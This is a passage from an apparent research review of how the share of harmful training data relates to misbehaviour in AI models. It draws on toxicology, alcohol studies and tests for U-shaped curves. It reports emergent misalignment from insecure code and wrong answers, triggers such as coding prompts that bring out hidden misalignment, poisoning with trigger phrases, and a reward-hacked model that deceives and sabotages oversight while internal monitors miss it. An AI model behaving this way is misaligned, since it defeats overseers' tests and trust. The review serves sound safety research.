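A more active feature is not itself a harm, and the dose that activates it might never affect users. But the 44 prompts missed real changes in a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on programming problems. The model scored 0% on the prompts even though its toxic persona feature had become more active and it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. In the code mixtures, too, scores on a test for security flaws rose above baseline at a lower dose than scores on tests of broader misbehaviour.

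Internal measures can also give false alarms. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked how far fine-tuning moved models along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes moved models a long way. In two runs, the same Llama model shifted by almost the same amount along the main direction, yet it gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time in one run and 29.2% in the other. A monitor using all seven directions worked much better, flagging 20 of 24 dangerous runs no later than the behavioural test did. An internal signal at a low dose is therefore a good reason to test behaviour more thoroughly, but it cannot replace the test.

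### Wrong answers in four professional fields

A second study of GPT-4o, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, September 2025), found a higher threshold. It covered coding, finance, health and law. Each training set again had 6,000 examples, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of them incorrect, and each arm had three seeds. Every field except coding had one series with obvious errors and another with subtle ones.

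Each model answered 100 questions from its own field and general questions used in earlier work on emergent misalignment. The table gives the percentage of general-question answers that the judge scored as evil.

| Incorrect data | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
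| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 | 0 |

The apparent threshold lies between 50% and 75% for finance and for obvious legal errors, between 75% and 90% for subtle legal errors, and above 90% for code, if code has one. The curve was steeper for subtle legal errors than for obvious ones, with lower rates at 75% but higher rates at 90%.

Harm appeared at lower shares of incorrect training data when the models were asked questions from their own fields. The finance model trained on data with 50% obvious errors gave dangerous answers to about 10% of finance questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The code models also got worse, although none of them produced an answer scored as evil. The share of poor or dangerous coding answers rose from 4% for the original model to 10% with half the data incorrect, 29% with 75% incorrect and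 49% with 90% incorrect.

The zeros in the table don't rule out a low rate of evil answers. The percentages are consistent with only about 40 scored answers per model, since 2.3% is one in 44 and 22.5% is nine in 40. If so, a model with a zero could have a true rate of up to about 7%. The average scores also suggest small changes below the cut-off. On a scale where 1 is harmless, the finance model trained on 50% subtle errors averaged 1.05, so at least one answer scored above 1 even though none counted as evil.

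Ouyang and colleagues also tested at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next token. If a bad answer becomes more likely but never the most likely, this test will not show it. A gradual change inside the model can therefore appear as a sudden change in its answers. Testing at temperature 0 might help explain why Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment with 90% incorrect code when Wang and colleagues had found some at 75%, although the two studies also used different data and graders.

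The paper also contradicts itself about the effects of 10–25% incorrect data. Its results section describes them as insignificant, but its conclusion describes a dramatic loss of performance and safety at 10%. Its tables support the results section. The table that should show misalignment for the health models repeats the finance figures, so the paper has no usable misalignment result for health, the field in which Wang and colleagues found the lowest threshold.

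### The same models with a coding prompt

The clearest evidence that a threshold depends on the endpoint measured comes from *Conditional misalignment*, released in April 2026. Its researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, training three models per dose. They asked each model eight standard questions, 100 times each, then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code.

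| Insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, GPT-4o seemed largely unaffected by insecure code, even when it made up as much as 90% of the training data. With the coding prompt, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned at a 20% share, and most of the rise in misalignment had happened by that point. Models trained on 5% insecure code also gave some misaligned answers. Larger samples would not have closed the gap between the two sets of results, because the standard questions omit the condition under which the models misbehave.

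The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the format alone does not make a model misbehave. Other coding contexts also brought out the behaviour, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. In the latter case, the trigger was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

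In another experiment, the harmful examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person felt bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to prompts that didn't mention fish or the sea, even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous, so the behaviour does not always need the trigger.

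A model can learn to be misaligned only when a trigger is present, even if its training data contains no harmless examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on bad medical advice with a trigger was misaligned 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Adding harmless examples to the training data changed these rates only slightly.

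Toxicologists would take the lowest no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) across all endpoints, which here is the one measured with the coding prompt. A developer can only include triggers that someone has thought to test. Working out which triggers to test is feasible when the harmful data is known to be insecure code, but much harder when bad examples have slipped into a large mixture unnoticed.

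### Single questions that peak in the middle

With the coding prompt, the average misalignment rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but some individual questions did not follow this pattern. When asked what it would want if the user could grant it a single wish, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often at an intermediate dose and less often at higher doses. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain dose.

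An average can hide such a turn in the rate for one question. Suppose that between doses of 20% and 90%, misaligned answers to one of eight questions fall from 60% to 20%, while the rate for each of the other seven rises from 17% to 30%. The average still rises, from 22.4% to 28.8%. A developer who reduced the harmful share could therefore make some answers worse even as the average improved. The average can also turn when no single question does, if the rate for one question rises and then levels off while the rate for another stays level and then falls.

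To check whether the turns were due to chance, the researchers trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so they concluded that noise could not explain the difference. Most experiments in this field use fewer seeds, and the turns appeared on several questions, which is further evidence against chance.

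Still, they seem to have singled out these questions after seeing the results, which makes a chance pattern more likely. When two equally precise estimates have the same true value, their 95% intervals fail to overlap about once in 180 comparisons. Eight questions with three pairs of doses each give 24 comparisons. If these were independent, the probability of at least one such gap would be about one in eight. Intervals from resampling only six models also tend to be too narrow, which raises the probability further.

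The scoring could also produce a fall. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code sometimes answer unrelated questions with code, which their grader did not count as misaligned. If a model trained on 90% insecure code does this more often for the wish question, its measured misalignment rate could drop even though the model is no better aligned. Reporting how many answers were code, refusals or nonsense at each dose would help to check this. Testing whether the fall recurs requires a new set of models, with the wish question and the expected fall written down before training.

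## What else changes when the harmful proportion changes

A change in the curve's direction may have a cause other than the harmful data, even if it recurs in new models. Changing the harmful proportion almost always changes something else too, such as how long the model trains or how much clean text it trains on. If that also affects the response, it confounds the experiment, because the researcher cannot tell which of the two changes produced the result. Confounding can make a real effect look larger or smaller than it is, or make a curve that only rises appear to fall first.

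### The J-shaped curve for alcohol

The dispute over moderate drinking shows how this happens. Many studies that follow large groups of people have found a J-shaped curve, in which death rates were lowest among light or moderate drinkers, higher among non-drinkers and highest among heavy drinkers. According to the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025), the committee advising on US dietary guidelines associated one to two drinks a day with the lowest mortality in a 2010 report.

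However, people choose how much they drink, and some stop because they are ill. A study that counts these former drinkers as non-drinkers puts unusually sick people in its zero-dose group, a problem called sick-quitter bias. In an invented example, 10% of lifetime abstainers die during a study, compared with 11% of light drinkers and 15% of heavy drinkers, so risk rises with each step. If 20% of former drinkers die, and former drinkers make up 30% of all non-drinkers, the death rate for non-drinkers is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%. That is higher than the 11% rate for light drinkers, so light drinking looks protective.

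*Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data* (Srivatsa, Farkouh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in a study of 6,755 Americans aged 45 to 84. More than half of the non-drinkers had drunk in the past. The researchers analysed the same data in four ways. The table gives hazard ratios for moderate drinkers (8 to 14 drinks a week). A ratio below 1 means events were rarer among them than in the comparison group.

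| Comparison group | Treatment of former drinkers | Heart attack | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-drinkers | Counted as non-drinkers | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Lifetime abstainers | Separate group | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Occasional drinkers | Separate group | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Occasional drinkers | Returned to their earlier level of drinking | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The apparent protection against the combined outcome almost disappeared. Separating out the former drinkers changed little, and most of the difference came from the new comparison group. Occasional drinkers, who have at most one drink a week, resemble regular drinkers in income and background more than lifetime abstainers do. The corrected curve still does not rise steadily, because light drinkers had a hazard ratio of 1.33 for the combined outcome in the last analysis, higher than that of moderate drinkers.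 The 95% confidence interval for heart attacks among moderate drinkers ran from 0.38 to 1.06, so real protection is still possible.

Results for deaths from all causes are similar. *Alcohol*, a review for the Nordic nutrition recommendations, describes Stockwell and colleagues' analysis of 87 studies. Low consumption was associated with 15% lower mortality before they adjusted for such biases and for study quality. After the adjustment, mortality was 3% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stockwell also co-authored the American study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

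Other researchers still find a benefit from moderate drinking. In *Wine consumption, Mediterranean diet, and cardiovascular risk in two Spanish cohorts*, people who had between half a drink and three drinks a day died at 0.80 times the rate of abstainers, or 0.82 times once the researchers excluded former drinkers. Participants chose how much to drink, so moderate drinkers may have been healthier in other ways.

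In an experiment on training data, the researcher assigns each model its dose, so already being unsafe is never the reason a model is in the zero-dose arm. But that arm can still differ from the others in ways besides dose.

### Count, proportion and exposure

If a training set contains N examples and a proportion p of them are harmful, it has U = Np harmful examples and N(1 − p) clean ones. If the model processes D examples during training, counting repeats, it sees each one D/N times on average. Its exposure to harmful data is Dp, the total number of times it sees a harmful example.

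These quantities cannot all vary independently. If N and D are fixed, raising p increases the harmful count and exposure and reduces the clean data. A researcher can keep U fixed while raising p by using a smaller dataset, but if the length of training stays the same, the model sees each harmful example more often.

Researchers can raise the harmful proportion by replacing clean data with harmful data or by adding harmful data to the clean data. The table shows three ways to raise the proportion to 20% for a model trained on 20 billion tokens of clean text, with amounts in billions of tokens.

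| Method | Clean text | Harmful text | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Swap harmful text in | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Add new harmful text | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Add five copies of the same harmful text | 20 | 5 (1 unique) | 25 |

Swapping clean text for harmful text keeps training the same length, but at 20% harmful it removes a fifth of the clean text, so a worse result could come from the missing clean text. Adding harmful text instead keeps all the clean text but makes training 25% longer. Reaching a harmful proportion p by adding takes p/(1 − p) times as much harmful text as clean text, so at 50% the training is twice as long as on the clean text alone. Adding copies of the same harmful text also makes it more repetitive than the clean text.

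The better method depends on the decision at hand. A developer with a fixed computing budget usually replaces whatever it filters out, which corresponds to swapping. A developer with little data would train for less time after filtering, which is the reverse of adding. The two methods can give different curves, so the best proportion found with one may not be the best for the other.

### Seven training sets for an image generator

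*No Safe Dose*, released in May 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to separate proportion from count. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on seven sets of captioned images. The full set had 7.94 million images, and a classifier had marked 96,000 of them as unsafe because they showed things such as violence, nudity or weapons. Another set left out the unsafe images, two had extra copies of them, and the last three were smaller.

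Every model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, so each processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats. Multiplying this by the unsafe share gives the exposure in the fourth column. Each model then generated 10,000 images, and the last column shows how many the classifier judged unsafe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Different unsafe images | Exposure to unsafe images | Unsafe output |
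|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.31 million | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 96,000 | 1.28 million | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.46 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.31 million | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 0.31 million | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.46 million | 26.2% |

In the four large sets, unsafe output rose with every dose and levelled off above 5%, with no sign of reversing. The rise came entirely from the 9,000 prompts designed to draw out unsafe images. On the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe in every arm, so a test with ordinary prompts would have found no effect at any dose.

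The rise from 0% to 1.2% is also larger than the variation between training runs. The researchers trained five models at each of these doses and tested each model five times. The highest of the 25 rates at 0% was 20.1%, and the lowest at 1.2% was 20.6%.

### Matched proportions and matched counts

The first planned comparison held the unsafe share at 1.2% and varied the size of the training set. Cutting the set from 7.94 million images to 1 million reduced the number of different unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100, but the rates of unsafe output, 20.6% and 21.5%, did not differ significantly. With only 100,000 images, the rate rose to 23.5%, perhaps because the set had too little variety. Training would have used each image about 256 times.

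The second comparison used the same 96,000 unsafe images in a set of 7.94 million and a set of 1 million. Unsafe output was 20.6% with the larger set and 26.2% with the smaller one. The researchers conclude that the proportion matters, not the count, which is right if the count means the number of different unsafe images. But the model trained on the smaller set saw each of those images about 26 times instead of 3, so its exposure was eight times as high. This comparison alone cannot show whether the proportion or the exposure caused the increase in unsafe output.

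To separate the effect of proportion from that of exposure, the researchers trained another model for 200,000 steps on data that was 0.6% unsafe. Its unsafe output was 18.4% at the halfway point and 18.8% at the end, and it stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% over the last 87,500 steps. Doubling the exposure at a fixed proportion therefore made almost no difference. By the end, the model had seen unsafe images as often as the 1.2% model had in 100,000 steps, and the 1.2% model's rate on the same prompts was 20.0%. The higher rate suggests that proportion matters, but the gap is only 1.2 percentage points, each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the researchers trained the 0.6% model only once.

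Training length did matter early in training. The rate for the 0% model fell from 33.5% after 25,000 steps to 15.6% after 100,000, a larger change than across the whole range of doses. If researchers stop before the rate levels off and train some models for longer than others, training length alone could produce much of the dose-response curve.

The extra copies in the 5% and 9.6% arms also changed the mix of harms, because the researchers took equal numbers of copies from nine categories of harm, some much rarer than others. Self-harm accounted for only 0.2% of the original unsafe images, or about 200, so the 9.6% arm must have contained each of these several hundred times on average. The mix matters because weapons made up 37.5% of the original unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise between 0% and 1.2%, while nudity made up 27.9% of the images and accounted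 for 1.8 points.

Repeated copies might also explain why the curve levels off, since a model may learn less from another copy than from a new image. This is probably not the main reason, because at 1.2%, the model trained on 12,100 different unsafe images produced about as much unsafe output as the one trained on 96,000.

### Unsafe output without unsafe training images

A model trained without any of the images that the classifier marked as unsafe still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. To check whether images the classifier had missed were responsible, the researchers trained another model only on images that four different classifiers all marked as safe. This excluded a further 14.7% of the set, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. They suspect that a model can combine parts learned from safe images into an unsafe one.

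The floor also depended on choices unrelated to the dose. Most of the experiment used images made by other AI models. When the researchers trained on 1.49 million real photographs instead, again with none marked as unsafe, the rate was 23.1%. When they kept the original images but replaced the component that reads the prompts with one trained to ignore unsafe content, the rate was 9.6%. These two zero-dose models differ by 13.5 points, more than the 9.8 points added by raising the unsafe share from 0% to 9.6%. Adding unsafe photographs to a set of AI-made images would have raised the share of photographs along with the dose, so some of the apparent effect of unsafe content could have come from photographs in general.

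The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images, which all four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output increased in every arm. Among the models trained on the large sets, the one whose set had no unsafe images had the biggest increase.

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
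| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

A difference like this could produce a U-shaped curve. If fine-tuning had raised the 0% model's rate by a few more points, it would have ended up less safe than the 1.2% model. But the order of the four models stayed the same, and the gap between the lowest and highest doses narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. Unlike the steering in Li and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning was not meant to make the models safer. The researchers think it made the models' images more realistic, which would raise the unsafe rate whatever the fine-tuning images showed.

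*No Safe Dose* limits its claim about proportion to a fixed training budget because proportion and exposure rise together in its main design. The researchers tested only a few dataset sizes and one family of models, and did not test reinforcement learning. Nine tenths of the test prompts were adversarial, a far higher share than in normal use. The paper counts as unsafe whatever the classifiers mark as unsafe.

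### Harmful ratio and harmful count in fine-tuning

In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 50, 100 or 200 examples, of which between 0% and 100% showed an assistant complying with a harmful request. The same number of harmful examples can therefore appear at several proportions. For example, 20 harmful examples are 40% of a set of 50, 20% of a set of 100 and 10% of a set of 200.

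The main outcome was a score calculated from the model's parameters rather than its answers. The researchers calculated the average change in parameters after training on harmful compliance alone, and the average change after training on harmless tasks and refusals. They then described each new model's change as a mixture of the two. The score is the harmful part's share of that mixture, from 0 to 1.

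Making the set four times as large at the same harmful proportion changed the score by less than 0.02 on average. When the researchers kept the count fixed, a higher proportion gave a higher score in every comparison. The proportion alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores, compared with 61% to 76% for the count alone.

As in the image experiment, though, training length was fixed. Each model processed 1,600 examples in 100 batches of 16, so a model trained with 10% harmful data saw harmful examples about 160 times whether the set contained 5 of them or 20. The number of different harmful examples mattered little, but the results cannot separate the effect of the harmful proportion from the effect of how many times a model saw harmful examples. The score also rose with attack success rates in a separate group of 300 models, but it is designed to increase from harmless to harmful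 training, so its steady rise does not rule out a reversal in the models' behaviour.

Raising the harmful proportion also adds prompts about harmful subjects, which might change a model regardless of the answers it learns. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The score rose with the share of harmful prompts only in the models trained to comply, so the subject of the prompts was not enough to explain the effect.

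Fixing the number of passes through the data instead of the number of steps could lead to a different conclusion. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), models given ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time with 1,000 examples and 63.2% with 2,500, apparently at the same harmful proportion. If the number of passes was also the same, the models with more examples trained for more steps and on more harmful examples. Someone looking only at these results might conclude that the number of harmful examples matters most.

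*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reached that conclusion for harmful examples with a trigger. The trigger may explain the difference. Clean examples without the trigger provide no evidence about how the model should behave when it is present, so adding more of them need not weaken what the model has learned. Without a trigger, clean and harmful examples give conflicting evidence about how to respond to the same prompts, so their proportions matter more.

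### Repeated text and longer training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured two of these confounders directly. They took a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 49 billion tokens and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one of six sources. One source consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. The others included ordinary web text, mathematics and educational text. The researchers then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and preference training. Preference training lowered every model's refusal rate on harmful requests, and they measured each drop in percentage points.

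The model trained on safety text lost 24.0 points and the one trained on web text lost 32.2. But there were only 219 million tokens of safety text, so training went through it 2.3 times on average, while the web text contained no repeats. The researchers therefore trained another model on a single pass of the safety text. The table shows how much refusal was lost on three tests in a separate set of runs.

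| Test | Web text, 500 million tokens | Safety text, 2.3 passes | Safety text, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| BeaverTails | 35.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| XSTest | 51.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

One pass gave most of the benefit, so repetition was not the main cause. The result is more convincing because the single pass involved less than half as much extra training, and the model still lost less of its tendency to refuse than the one trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

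Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of longer training by fine-tuning one copy of the original model without extra pretraining. It lost 37.8 points of refusal, compared with 32.2 for the model given about 1% more training on ordinary web text, a difference of 5.6 points. Without the web-text comparison, they would have credited the safety text with the full 13.8-point benefit over no extra training, although web text gave two fifths of it. They seem to have run the extra pretraining only once for each source and varied the seed only in later stages, so the exact figures are uncertain.

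Mathematical text gave no protection, but educational text written by a language model gave some, especially on XSTest. Harmless text can therefore produce part of an effect that looks specific to safety text, which is a good reason to include more than one kind of harmless text as a control.

### Training length and style in the 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of C4, so the models given more toxic text also trained for longer. The 5.6 billion extra tokens given to the model with the most toxic text make up 22% of its total text and equal 28% of its clean text, and neither figure matches the stated 25%.

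Longer training could help create a U-shaped curve. Suppose extra training of any kind makes a model easier to detoxify, with most of the benefit coming from the first few billion tokens, while toxic text steadily makes the model worse. Toxicity after treatment would then fall at first and rise later, even if toxic text never helped. The model with no 4chan text would look worse for a reason unrelated to its dose, like the non-drinkers in the alcohol studies.

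The 10% model trained on only about 2 billion extra tokens, and it predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the C4-only model, so the extra training did not make it better in general. A tenth more training also seems unlikely to explain, by itself, why toxicity after preference training fell by more than half on one of the two tests. Longer training may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

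The difference in style between the two sources is a more serious problem. Unlike most web pages, 4chan posts are short, informal replies full of slang, often about politics and ethnic groups. Adding them gives the model more toxic text, but also more conversation, slang and text about the groups in ToxiGen. Any of these could make toxicity easier to recognise or suppress. Li and colleagues suggest that the posts may have improved general knowledge by making the language in the training data more diverse, and harmless forum posts could do the same.

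A control with harmless forum text would distinguish between these explanations. The following arms use the same amounts of text as the original experiment, measured in billions of tokens.

| C4 | Harmless forum text | 4chan | Total | Share of 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0% |
| 25.7 | 0 | 0 | 25.7 | 0% |
| 20.1 | 5.6 | 0 | 25.7 | 0% |
| 20.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 25.7 | 10% |
| 20.1 | 0 | 5.6 | 25.7 | 22% |

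The first two arms differ only in how much C4 they contain, so comparing them shows the effect of longer training. The second and third show what happens when forum text replaces some of the C4. In the last three, the amount of C4, the amount of forum text and the length of training stay the same while toxic posts replace harmless ones. If the model with harmless forum text were as easy to detoxify as the one with 10% 4chan, toxicity would explain little of the original result. If only the models with 4chan text improved, Li and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

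The harmless posts would have to resemble the toxic ones in length, slang and subject. Posts from a moderated hobby forum would match the conversational style but not the subject. Harmless posts from 4chan itself would match both better, though a classifier would have to pick them out and would miss some veiled insults. A different classifier should score the finished models, because otherwise any kind of toxicity the classifier misses would affect both the dose and the response.

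## Testing whether a dose-response curve turns

Asking what caused a turn makes sense only after a researcher has shown that the curve turns. In an experiment with several doses, noise can make scores rise between some doses and fall between others. A formula fitted to the scores can also turn where the data do not. Economists, psychologists and toxicologists have all faced this problem, and their tests differ mainly in how much they assume about the shape of the curve.

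### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

The most common method is to fit a quadratic equation, y = a + bx + cx², where x is the dose and y is the response. The fitted curve is a U if c is positive and an inverted U if c is negative, and it turns at x = −b/(2c). Researchers often report a U if c differs significantly from zero and the turning point falls within the range of the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, argue that this standard is too weak, because c can also be significant when the relationship bends without changing direction.

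For example, suppose a model gives toxic replies 10%, 22%, 27%, 29%, 30% and 30% of the time as the harmful proportion rises from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. The rate never falls, but a quadratic fitted to these six invented figures peaks at 31.0%, at a harmful proportion of about 19%, and then drops to 29.1%. The p-value for c, which is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true relationship were a straight line, is only 0.014. A quadratic cannot level off, so if it follows the steep rise at low doses, it has to fall later.

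Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a psychology paper that concluded people are most creative when they use AI moderately. In the study, 188 workers rated their own AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated the workers' creativity. About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 for AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the lightest users, and fitting that rise made the curve bend down among the heaviest users. The downturn disappeared when Simonsohn removed the lightest users, even though the data for the heaviest users had not changed.

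### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum's alternative builds on a general test that Sasabuchi published in 1980. The slope of a quadratic at dose x is b + 2cx. To test for a U, a researcher compares two hypotheses about the slopes at the lowest and highest doses:

- Null hypothesis: the slope at the lowest dose is zero or positive, or the slope at the highest dose is zero or negative, or both.
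- Alternative hypothesis: the slope at the lowest dose is negative and the slope at the highest dose is positive.

The researcher fits the curve, calculates both slopes with their standard errors, and runs a one-sided t-test on each. The curve counts as a U only if both tests are significant, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. For an inverted U, the signs are reversed. The method also works with some other formulas, such as one that uses 1/x instead of x², as long as the curve can turn only once.

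Lind and Mehlum tried the test on 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. Economists have long suspected that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. Both b and c were clearly significant, with absolute t-values of 2.8 and 2.9. The downward slope at the highest incomes had a t-value of only 1.85 and a p-value of about 0.03, because the estimated turning point was close to the top of the range. The data still supported an inverted U, but less strongly than under the usual method.

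On the six invented figures for toxic replies, this test gives a p-value of 0.051, so a false turn falls just short of significance. If a second set of models produced the same six figures, the p-value would fall to 0.0015. More data make the mistake worse because the test assumes that the true curve is a quadratic. Simonsohn (2017) makes this objection to Lind and Mehlum's test in *Two-lines*. In his simulations, quadratic regressions often indicated U shapes in relationships that had none. According to the abstract of the published version, *Two Lines*, the false-positive rate can reach 100%, for instance when the true relationship is logarithmic.

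### Fitting two separate lines

Simonsohn's own test does not require a formula for the whole curve. It has three steps:

1. Choose a breakpoint that divides the doses into low and high.
2. Fit one straight line to the low doses and another to the high doses, without forcing the lines to meet.
3. Report a turn only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant.

Each slope estimates the average trend on its side of the breakpoint, even if the true relationship there is curved, so the lines do not need to fit the data well. If the lines had to meet at the breakpoint, data on one side would affect the slope on the other, and false positives could become common again.

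The hardest part is choosing the breakpoint. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. This detected real U shapes more often than the other rules he tried. On the AI and creativity data, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81, so there was no evidence of a downturn.

After Simonsohn released the test, a reader named Yair Heller found a case in which it gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side than on the other. Simonsohn now recommends standard errors that allow for unequal noise. The test also suits surveys with hundreds of different values of x better than it suits training experiments. In an experiment with five arms, one of the lines may cover only two doses, so its slope is just the difference between two arms.

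A researcher could instead fit a flexible curve that follows the data closely. Simonsohn recommends such curves for displaying data but not for testing, because the researcher has to choose how much to smooth them, and whether a U appears may depend on that choice.

### Umbrella tests

*K-Sample Rank Tests for Umbrella Alternatives* (Mack and Wolfe, 1981) presents a test for an inverted U, the "umbrella" of the title. The test fits the usual design of a training experiment, with a few arms and several models in each. It uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no formula for the curve, and an extreme score has limited influence.

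RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, gives the hypotheses. If θ₁ to θₖ are the typical responses in k arms, in order of dose, and arm m is the suspected peak, they are:

- Null hypothesis: θ₁ = θ₂ = … = θₖ.
- Alternative hypothesis: θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₘ ≥ … ≥ θₖ, with at least one strict inequality.

The researcher compares models from different arms on the same side of the peak and counts how often the model nearer the peak has the higher score. A count far above what chance would produce is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the peak's position is unknown, the software estimates it from the data and accounts for the estimation by shuffling the scores between arms many times. To test for a U-shaped curve, the researcher counts lower scores instead.

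Because of the words "at least one", a curve that rises and then stays level satisfies the alternative hypothesis, so a significant result does not prove a turn. Suppose a researcher trains ten models at each of three doses, 0%, 10% and 20%. Every model at 0% is more toxic than every model at 10%, while the models at 10% and 20% do not differ. A test for a U with its lowest point at 10% compares 100 pairs of models on each side of that dose. All 100 pairs between 0% and 10% fit the pattern, as do about 50 of those between 10% and 20%. The total of 150 is 2.2 standard errors above the 100 expected by chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.014, even though toxicity never rises. The researcher would have to compare the 10% and 20% arms in a separate test to find that out.

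### Six checkpoints for animal studies

Toxicologists usually have few dose groups and small numbers of animals, so they have combined statistical tests with expert judgement. The 2021 review by More and colleagues for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) describes a set of six checkpoints that Beausoleil and colleagues had devised for the agency in 2016. Each is a question about one data set with at least five dose groups, and the data set passes if the answer is no:

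1. Could random variation around a flat line explain the apparent turn?
2. Could random variation around a monotonic curve explain it?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the size of the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve steeper or shallower than is biologically realistic?
6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

The first two checkpoints use significance tests. For the other four, assessors look at a plot of the responses with their confidence intervals.

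Beausoleil and colleagues applied the checkpoints to 179 data sets from animal experiments. Only 10 passed all six, and another 36 passed five. A single outlying dose group probably accounted for the apparent turn in most of the data sets. According to the Food Packaging Forum, they also analysed 13 data sets from experiments on cells or tissues, none of which passed all six.

Ten out of 179 is about 6%, but this is not an estimate of how many chemicals have non-monotonic curves. The review looked for studies that had reported signs of a turn, which might make its pass rate higher than that of toxicology as a whole. Failing a checkpoint also does not prove that a curve is monotonic. Three separate studies found that caffeine made rats or mice more active at low doses and less so at high ones. All three failed the third checkpoint, yet More and colleagues accept the turn as real. One outlying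 group is a reasonable explanation for a turn in a single study, but a much less likely one when other laboratories find the same pattern. The checkpoints cannot account for such agreement because they assess one data set at a time.

### Resampling the published data

Chevillotte and colleagues re-examined the same collection of studies in 2017 with a method that gives a percentage instead of a list of passes and failures. It works from summary figures, which is useful because many papers do not publish individual measurements. The method has four steps:

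1. Use the published average and spread at each dose to simulate a new set of measurements.
2. Repeat this to produce 10,000 simulated experiments.
3. Test the differences between doses in each one, and classify its curve as flat, rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted-U or more complex.
4. Report the percentage of simulated experiments in each class.

The results can depend heavily on how the computer draws the simulated measurements. More and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, which draws values at random, and Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over the likely range. The table shows how often each method produced the stated shape.

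| Response | Shape | Monte Carlo | Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate two hours after atropine and scopolamine | U | 66.1% | 99.98% |
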